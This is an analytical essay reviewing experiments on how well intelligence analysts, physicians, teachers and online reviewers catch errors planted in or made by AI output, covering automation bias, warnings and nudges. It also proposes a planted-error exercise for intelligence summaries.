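DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach, because none exists. That may well be right, but an agency that accepts some errors still needs to know how many its analysts will catch.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that the military began to act on the claim. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as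 AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). This natural error got past the analyst and came close to causing serious harm. A single incident doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody outside the military knows how many similar errors analysts stopped or how many went unnoticed.

Analysts will probably miss some errors. Text from a language model tends to sound authoritative, so they may give it more weight than the evidence deserves, especially when short of time. *Judgment Under Tempo*, by a US naval intelligence analyst named Edmondson, argues that digital platforms in general can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain when they reward speed and easily read output, and that these pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error". No published research appears to have measured either effect in working analysts. But if Edmondson is right, planted errors could reveal the problem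 sooner than waiting for visible mistakes would.

#### An experiment with soldiers

The most relevant experiment tested whether AI improves analysis, without planted errors. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 students from a German master's course in intelligence and security, and 29 remained in the analysis. All were active-duty soldiers. They had to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were unrelated but contained the same keywords.

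Fourteen participants had an AI tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarised the articles, and labelled names, places and dates. The other 15 used the same interface with ordinary keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and 5 minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts set the standard of comparison by doing the task without AI or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average.

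The group with AI scored higher overall, and its probability ratings were closer to the experts'. It did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the gas had injured. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on questions that called for a longer argument from ambiguous material. The AI group was no more confident in its answers than the other group.

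Two trick questions come closest to testing oversight. The first was which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and there were none. The AI search answered both incorrectly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit the question.

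Nitzl and colleagues do not discuss how many participants repeated those wrong answers, but the AI group outscored the other group on every factual question except one. So on at least one of the trick questions, people whose tool gave a wrong answer still did better on average than people without the tool. Some people with the tool must have ignored its answer or checked it against the articles. This is weak evidence, because with groups this small a difference on one question could easily be chance, and people in the other group may have run out of time.

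The study has other limits as a guide to real intelligence work. The participants were students, there was only one scenario, and the collection of 50 articles was small enough to handle with keyword search. The scoring measured agreement with the experts, so a participant who used AI to find something the experts had overlooked would have received no credit for it. The three AI functions were available together, so the results can't show which of them helped.

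#### Reviewers of open-source intelligence

The July 2026 survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* divided the field into nine kinds of work and found proposals for human oversight in five of them. It found at best partial evaluations of that oversight, and none in the papers on AI agents. Of the studies it reviewed, 14 dealt mainly with collecting information, 12 with analysing it, and four with human review.

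The models' own error rates are almost as poorly documented. Of the 48 papers the survey examined in most detail, only one measured how often an open-source intelligence system put invented or unsupported claims in its final output, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. For most of these systems, then, nobody has published either the share of output that is wrong or the share of errors that a reviewer would catch. The survey's studies were chosen by hand, so it may have missed some tests.

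The survey describes one direct test of expert reviewers. Ten professional threat hunters, who search for attackers inside computer networks, judged whether reports about cyber threats were true. They accepted most of the false reports and were as likely to accept a false report as a real one.

Equal acceptance rates mean that the reviewers could not tell real reports from false ones. If they had accepted 70% of each, for example, their catch rate and false alarm rate would both have been 30%, the same as if they had rejected three reports in ten at random. Ten people are too few to establish a rate for the profession, but the result suggests that expertise offers little protection when reviewers have to rely on how a report reads. Fluent wording and proper citations did not distinguish the real reports from the false ones, so reviewers would have needed evidence from outside the report.

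#### How an error affects memory

An error can also affect readers after they finish reading the report. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, using police reports, which some forces now write with AI. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and rated their impressions of what had happened.

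The false information worsened participants' memory of the incident and changed their impressions of it, most of all among those who identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors in the report and watching footage from an officer's body camera both largely succeeded in reducing these effects.

These participants already had the correct facts when they encountered the false ones. An intelligence analyst who reviews a draft on a familiar subject is in a similar position and may be tempted to check it from memory. The experiment suggests that this is risky because the draft can alter the analyst's memory, so it is safer to check the draft against the original evidence.

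Most tests with planted errors tell people to look for mistakes, and the success of the first safeguard suggests that this instruction may itself protect them. An analyst who reads a draft during ordinary work, without the instruction, could be misled more easily than the test result indicates.

### A possible exercise for intelligence summaries

No published study appears to have planted errors in AI-written intelligence summaries and tested whether working analysts catch them with normal access to the sources. The methods above provide most of what such a test would need.

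The testers start with a question about a past event and perhaps 15 unclassified documents. A model writes a one-page summary that ends in a judgment. Two experienced analysts check every claim against the documents and correct the model's mistakes to produce a sound version. The testers then make a second version with one claim changed.

The change should matter to the conclusion. For example, the question might be whether a country is preparing to reopen an air base. According to the documents, workers repaired the runway but fuel deliveries stopped in March. The testers change the summary to say that deliveries resumed in March, which makes reopening look much more likely, and adjust its final judgment to match. In other cases they might remove a caveat or present a denial as a confirmation. Some of the planted errors should also be omissions, as in the summaries that OpenAI's contractors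 wrote.

Before anyone reviews the summary, the testers write down the changed claim, the passage that contradicts it, and what a reviewer must point out to get credit. They also need to know what judgment the documents support. A group of experienced analysts can determine this by working from the documents alone without a time limit, as the seven experts did for Nitzl and colleagues. The actual outcome is a poor substitute because a sensible judgment can turn out wrong.

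Each analyst receives summaries on several subjects. Whether a given summary is the sound or the altered version is chosen at random, with most of them sound. The analyst has the documents, the usual search tools and a realistic deadline. He or she edits each summary and comments on it as usual, and also gives a personal judgment of how likely the event is, with a level of confidence. The instructions describe this as ordinary review and do not mention planted errors, though the analysts should have agreed beforehand to take part in a study that may withhold some details.

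The testers score detection and judgment separately, because one does not guarantee the other. An analyst may correct the claim about fuel but still think the base will probably reopen. Another may overlook the claim but reach the right judgment from other evidence. The following invented figures show 100 reviews of altered summaries.

| | Judgment fits the documents | Judgment leans towards the false claim | Total |
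|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst found the changed claim | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Analyst missed it | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The catch rate is 50%, and 46% of the judgments lean the wrong way. Some analysts would have made the same misjudgment from a sound summary, so the planted error did not cause all of those. If 15% of the analysts who reviewed the sound version leaned the same way, the error accounts for about 31 percentage points. The sound versions are also used to measure the false alarm rate.

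A record of which documents each analyst opened would help to explain the misses. Analysts who never opened the document on fuel deliveries may have lacked time or trusted the summary too much. More time might not help analysts who opened it and still missed the error. Another group could review the same summaries with a critic model, to test whether it improves their judgments as well as their catch rate. All this would take many more reviews than the 14 or 15 people per group in the German experiment could provide.

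The exercise would test whether analysts notice when a summary departs from its sources, but analysts who do this well could still believe a false source. This is a serious limitation for open-source intelligence, since one study in the survey estimated that about 9% of the content in 48 Twitter communities devoted to it was misinformation. Testers could also plant a false document to see whether analysts question it, but they should report that result separately, because a summary that accurately repeats a false document contains no summarising error.

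The report about the Chinese ship shows how far a false claim can spread, so the exercise should run on a separate system, use past events, and keep a clear record of every altered summary. Afterwards, the testers should show each analyst the false claims next to the passages that contradict them. Otherwise some analysts may later remember the false claims as fact, as the readers of the police reports did.

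## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Testers can take a written medical case with a known correct diagnosis, plant an error in the model's advice about it, and see whether the physician's own diagnosis is wrong too. Physicians don't have to mark the error, as a code reviewer would, so the score measures whether the error carried over into their diagnosis.

Qazi and colleagues describe a test of this kind in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could open ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for a case or ignore them, and could use conventional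 reference sources.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as "subtle yet clinically significant" errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

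| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The unadjusted differences are 11.6 and 14.4 points, and statistical adjustment made both larger. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

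These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because only three of the six cases contained them. Each group made 132 diagnoses, six from each of 22 physicians. The percentages correspond to roughly 120 correct first diagnoses with error-free advice and 100 with the planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole difference comes from the three altered ones. Physicians given wrong advice would then have got about 62% of the altered cases right, compared with about 90% in the other group.

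Even the 62% includes physicians who never saw the wrong advice. Suppose 30% of the altered cases went to physicians who didn't open the recommendation, and they got 90% of those right. The physicians who opened it would then have been right only about half the time. This is a rough estimate, because physicians who skip the advice may differ from those who read it.

### Wrong advice against right advice

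No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm the errors did with the loss of any help correct advice would have given. If unaided physicians would have got 62% of the altered cases right, the wrong advice did no harm and only failed to help. If they would have got 90% right, correct advice would not have helped in these cases, and the errors caused the whole gap. The results fit both possibilities and anything between them.

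This comparison suits a hospital that already uses such a tool and wants to know how much worse physicians perform when its advice is wrong than when it is correct. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the tool needs a comparison with physicians working without it, and that group is missing here.

The trial also didn't measure how much the 20-hour course helped, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course. It didn't prevent the effect, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

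In the group with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so these physicians may have been more alert than they would be at work. But no patient depended on the answers, and some physicians may check more carefully when treating a real patient.

A mammography study published in July 2026 did include unaided readings, though the errors were an AI tool's own rather than planted. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team had 10 readers examine screening mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final test set. In those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. The tool clearly did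 harm in these cases, because readers missed cancers they had found without it.

False marks had no such effect. In the 14 healthy cases where the tool had wrongly marked something, the readers' median specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. A false mark gives the reader a spot to examine, which a missed cancer does not. The study was small and the tool was wrong in nearly half the cases, so the size of the drop would probably be different in ordinary screening. Still, the study suggests that testers who plant only false findings could overestimate how safe a tool is.

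### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

In a reply to the 2025 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that inaccurate information harms diagnosis whatever its source, so "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the result. On this view, a colleague's mistaken opinion could have lowered the scores just as much.

The trial varied the content of the advice but not its source, so it can't rule out that physicians would follow the same wrong advice from a colleague. Whether "automation bias" is the right name depends partly on how the term is defined. If it covers any failure to check a machine's output, physicians who repeat a planted error may well show it, even if they would trust a colleague just as readily. But the term also suggests that people check advice less carefully because it comes from a machine, and the trial provides no evidence for that.

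Another control group could settle the matter if it received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attributed to a human physician.

| Group to compare with physicians who get wrong advice labelled as ChatGPT's | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Right advice, also labelled as ChatGPT's (the trial's own control) | Harm from the errors plus the loss of correct help |
| No advice | Harm from the errors alone |
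| The same wrong advice, labelled as a physician's | Any additional effect of believing that it came from a machine |

If the scores were equally low under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right about these cases. If they were lower under the ChatGPT label, attributing the advice to a machine would have an effect of its own. Ideally, each label would also appear on correct advice, since people who distrust a source might reject its good advice as well as its bad.

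In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written advice that was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy considerably, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, yet inaccurate advice lowered their accuracy about as much under either label. Physicians' stated trust in a tool may therefore not predict well whether they will follow it.

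This supports the reply but doesn't settle the question for language models. The advice in the 2021 study was short and written by people, and a chatbot's long, fluent answer may persuade differently. The label can also matter under other conditions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials with only correct advice, and found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI.

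The reason physicians accept wrong advice matters less for measuring a catch rate than for choosing a remedy, because a missed error reaches the patient whatever the reason. If physicians put special trust in machines, reminding them that AI makes mistakes is a sensible response. If they are too ready to accept any ready-made diagnosis, it may work better to have them write down their own before they see anyone else's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some support for this approach. It reports on research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

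### Experience

Studies of medical images suggest that experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

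When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7% when it was right. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Like the Pakistani trial, the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone.

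*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest that they are not.

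### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without restricting them. The 72 physicians had again received AI training, and they diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups now received deliberate, clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases.

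One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it is sometimes wrong, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The researchers had three language models from different families rate each recommendation, and used the average to produce the rating and the colour. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry under the same title gives the planned colour rules: red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

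The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. The result doesn't show how much of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial the nudge would recover, because the follow-up had different physicians, a newer model, and no group with error-free advice.

It is unclear whether the nudge also made physicians reject more correct advice. The abstract reports only one difference in scores, with no separate result for the three sound recommendations. If that difference is an average over all six cases, it could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the altered cases and no change on the sound ones. It could equally reflect a gain of 20 points on the altered cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones, in which case the nudge could lower overall scores in a hospital where most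 of the advice is correct.

Such a loss is quite possible under the planned rules. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, a correct recommendation with an average rating of 88% would get a red light. Green required complete confidence from all three models, so many correct recommendations may have got a warning colour. The full results could show whether the loss occurred if they list, for each colour, how often physicians accepted correct and wrong recommendations.

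The word "nudge" also understates what the coloured light provided. Three models had in effect reviewed each recommendation, so the physicians received the results of a review as well as a reminder to be careful. The improvement may have come from greater care, from the information in the colours, or from both. Testers could separate these effects by giving one group only the accuracy reminder. They could also show a green light on some of the planted errors, to see how many physicians stop checking when they see it.

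The critic might help less in practice. Language models may fairly easily spot an error that somebody inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation. But an error that ChatGPT makes on its own may look plausible to other models too, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. In the code-review studies, different models often found the same bugs, which suggests that they may also share blind spots. If so, the light would be green on some of the errors where physicians most need a warning.

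### Warning people that an AI can be wrong

A warning costs much less than a panel of models. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments, first with university students and then with paid online participants. None were recruited as physicians. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on 10 of them, always those with one mixture of colours. Participants then classified further samples without the AI.

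In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. On the samples where the AI was wrong, these groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The first two groups had received the same information in different words, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The group told that 20% were wrong did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, after the students without a figure had started to follow the AI more.

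A general warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased also reduced errors in the second experiment. Error rates on the affected samples averaged about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. The third experiment repeated the test with more people, and the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the affected samples and unwarned ones on 35%. A group working entirely without the AI made errors on only 4%.

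The Pakistani trials had no unaided group like this one. In this task, the wrong advice itself led people to make many mistakes that they would hardly ever have made without it. On a different mixture, where the AI was right, its advice helped: people working alone made errors 13% of the time, and those with the AI 5% or less.

The warnings did not noticeably reduce acceptance of correct advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on samples where the AI was right. But participants could check each suggestion by looking at the sample, so a sceptical person still got the answer right. A physician who distrusts a correct diagnosis of a rare disease may have no such easy way to check it.

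The warning had a clearer benefit after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning went on to make its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples. The rate was 15% for participants who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that never used it. A test that ends when the advice stops would miss this effect.

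Feedback on outcomes may not correct such mistakes either. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated a series of these patients and struggled to learn that all of them were equally sensitive, even though the outcomes they saw showed this.

Explanations are another popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, some with advice from GPT-4 that included its natural errors. The radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

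Their figures on wrong advice give that conclusion little support. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw the model's reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or no explanation. Much of the gain may therefore have come from cases where the model was right. Radiologists did much worse with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, which was meant to make them consider alternatives. When the top entry was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. *From model failure to system harm* cites a larger study of 457 clinicians, in which explanations based on the images did not significantly protect people from wrong advice either.

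## Wrong grades and wrong figures given to people asked to check them

The trials with physicians in Pakistan could not show whether a wrong answer does more damage because it comes from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by showing teachers the same wrong mark and telling some that an AI had given it and others that a colleague had. A larger experiment had paid online workers check figures from company reports. It attributed every figure to an AI and varied how the checking was organised.

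### The same wrong mark under two labels

The 1,339 participants taught in ordinary day schools across Greece. Each saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise in their own subject area, a list labelling each part correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw work with four parts right, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with one part right, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. A computer randomly chose which version each teacher saw and whether the 5 came from a colleague or an AI. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

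The researchers designed the exercises with a small panel, mostly educators, and no AI did any of the grading. They used ChatGPT-4o to check that the grading mistakes resembled those of a language model. Teachers who saw the same exercise and the same direction of error therefore had identical information, apart from the label.

The researchers scored each teacher by the "grading fairness gap", which is the absolute distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

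gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in either direction. A teacher who gave 7 or 9 to work worth 8 had a gap of 1.

| Wrong mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

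Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap for harsh marks 22% larger. The two averages differ by only 0.200 points, which is about 14% of 1.384. The 22% comes from a regression, which estimates the label's effect while holding other differences between teachers constant. With only county and subject held constant, the estimate is 0.264 points, or 19%. It rose to 0.300 points, or 22%, when the researchers also adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and strictness on a practice exercise.

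Such adjustments are legitimate because random assignment makes groups alike only on average. But all three figures estimate the same effect, and the 95% interval around the largest runs from about 8% to 36%, so the label's effect may have been modest or substantial.

For lenient marks, the gap was slightly smaller with the AI label, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The label may still have had an effect, because the interval is more than twice as wide as the one for harsh marks and includes an increase of 0.300.

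Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on the direction of the error, but the evidence that the two effects differ is weaker than the headline suggests. The adjusted estimates differ by about 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28 if they are independent, so the difference could well be due to chance. The paper does report a significant difference from a model that combines both groups, so the conclusion depends on that model.

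The registered plan gives another reason for caution. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The public part of the plan does not mention harsh and lenient marks. Averaged over both kinds of mark, the raw gap was only about 0.04 points larger with the AI label, so there would be little to report without separating them. The separation is sensible, and the plan may provide for it in a part that the registry keeps private. Still, it would be good to see the asymmetry in a second experiment, and the same team has registered one that could test it, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), in which teachers see AI recommendations of varying strictness.

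#### How much of the error remained

Teachers left a large part of the error in place under both labels. The suggested mark was always 3 points off. When a harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, the average remaining gap was 1.384 points, or about 46% of the error. With the AI label it was 53%. For lenient marks, 64% of the error remained with the colleague label and 60% with the AI label. That last figure is an average gap of 1.8 points, so many teachers clearly did not return to the fair mark, although Goulas and colleagues write that teachers do so when AI grades are lenient.

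This is surprising, since a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the correct parts and multiplying by two. The researchers made the task easy on purpose, so that teachers who left the mark uncorrected would be doing so because they were reluctant to override it, not because they didn't know the answer. But some teachers may have disagreed that each part was worth exactly two points, or disliked giving any student a 2. Every group saw a 5 before marking the work, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggestion caused.

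The catch rate also can't be worked out from the average gap alone. A gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers left the 5 alone and half gave the fair mark, or that every teacher moved halfway to the fair mark. If every teacher had either left the mark alone or corrected it fully, they would have missed 46% of harsh marks labelled as a colleague's and 53% of those labelled as an AI's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, which would be right in that case, but not if teachers corrected the marks labelled as an AI's just as often but by smaller amounts.

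Every suggested mark was wrong, so the study could not measure a false alarm rate either. Because each teacher judged only one piece of work, the results can't show whether some people repeatedly miss errors or whether teachers' attention declines as they work through a pile of exam papers.

#### Why teachers might defer to the AI

After entering their mark, teachers rated the supposed grader from −5 to +5 on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect on harsh marks each rating explained. They attribute 73% of it to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap. Their explanation, which Megalokonomou gave to Monash Business School, is that teachers take harshness as a sign of a competent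 grader.

The ratings are hard to reconcile with this. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even for harsh marks, although the difference was smaller than for lenient ones. The part of the effect attributed to perceived ability is the label's effect on the rating multiplied by the rating's relationship with the gap. If the AI label lowered the rating, this product can be positive only if lower ratings went with larger gaps, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader because it seems able. Elsewhere in the paper, Goulas and colleagues interpret the same result as meaning that the AI label raised perceived competence, which contradicts their description of the ratings. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a mark and may have wanted to justify it. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

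The teachers' general opinion of AI did not predict how they would act as a group. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, but the teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that Megalokonomou found this contrast the most surprising result. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment showed a similar contrast.

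The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology, widening the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points in each group. Among older teachers, science teachers and the other comparison groups, the effect was small and could have been zero. Megalokonomou concludes that the people who promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the intervals for some of these groups overlap. An effect that is significant for younger teachers but not for older ones doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

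### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine kind of checking. They recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, and the participant could accept the figure or flag it as wrong.

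This study also used no AI. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand to control where the errors appeared. They modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with such tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

Everyone saw the same three tables first. The other seven followed in random order, and only these counted towards the score. Four of the seven had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong figure "undercorrection" and flagging a correct one "overcorrection", so the catch rate is one minus the undercorrection rate, and the false alarm rate is the overcorrection rate.

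The researchers varied three parts of the job independently, which produced eight groups. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they flagged a figure, and the others only had to flag it. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and half saw three wrong ones. Just before they began, half read that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of the normal £1.95. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a short survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

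| What differed | Wrong figures caught | Correct figures flagged (false alarms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging also required the right value | Fewer | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without the requirement |
| First three suggestions were wrong | No clear change | Slight increase, possibly chance | No clear change |
| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful change | Slight increase, too small to matter | No meaningful change |
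| More favourable attitude to AI | Fewer | Fewer | Lower |

#### The effort of correcting an error

Participants who had to type the right value let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors in the abstracts of both the preprint and the 2026 version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, but they don't mention the drop in false alarms in either. Accuracy was 2 percentage points higher with the requirement, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics.

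With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy can rise by 2 points only if false alarms fall by more than catches do. If the catch rate had fallen by 3 points, for example, the false alarm rate must have fallen by almost 9. In signal detection terms, the requirement seems mainly to have made people less ready to object, with little sign that it made them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

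Beck and colleagues think people flagged less to save themselves work. That is plausible, since survey respondents are known to answer "no" when "yes" leads to more questions. But having to supply the right value also makes people look for it, and someone who finds no better figure in the table may drop a groundless objection. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they have different practical consequences. An organisation that wants to catch more errors should remove work that only discourages objections, such as a long form, but it may want to keep a step that makes the reviewer look at the evidence again.

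Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, which would remove the incentive to accept a wrong figure. It would probably also produce more false alarms for the second group to sort out, so it makes most sense where missing an error would do serious harm and checking again takes little effort.

The false alarm results come from only a few tables, one of which was unusual. To recognise that a figure from BlackBerry's report was correct, participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% got it right. This was probably one of the three correct figures in the scored set. If so, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the average false alarm rate. Using a different table could have changed that rate far more than any of the experimental conditions did.

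#### First impressions and payment

Beck and colleagues expected people to distrust the AI if its first three suggestions were wrong, and to become careless if they were right. Neither effect was noticeable. Participants may have judged each table separately. Many may also have missed some of the three early errors, which could make them distrust the AI only if they noticed them.

The result is weak evidence about how people check a model that is reliable for months. The two groups saw suggestions of different quality for only three tables, at a little over a minute each, and after that the error rate was the same for both groups. In the older field experiment with recruiters, the quality of the recommendations differed throughout.

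Offering a bonus did not meaningfully improve accuracy either, but the bonus was small and only one in ten participants could win it. A participant with an average chance could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the normal payment. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too little, and also suggest that participants were already doing their best at a hard task. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for each planted error they get right, rather than for finishing ahead of other people, which this experiment does not test.

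#### Attitudes to AI

Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more wrong figures than those who viewed it favourably, and they were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

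Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so scepticism itself may not be the cause; sceptics might also be more careful people. They also had an advantage in this test because four of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose one person flags 5 percentage points more of the wrong figures than another, and 5 points more of the correct ones. That person is more accurate when 57% of the figures are wrong, as in this test, but clearly less accurate when 2% are. An employer who hired sceptics because of this result might catch more errors but also get far more false alarms than the accuracy figures suggest.

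Age showed a similar pattern in both experiments. Participants over 34 missed fewer errors than younger ones in the emissions task, and the AI label had its clearest effect on Greek teachers under 51. The measures differ too much for one result to count as a replication of the other, but neither supports the idea that people who grew up with the technology will be better at checking it.

#### The kind of error

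Detection rates varied most by type of error, not by payment, effort or attitudes. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong or mixed up, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules about what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were on the screen. They spent no longer on wrong figures than on correct ones, averaging 54 seconds and 55 seconds respectively.

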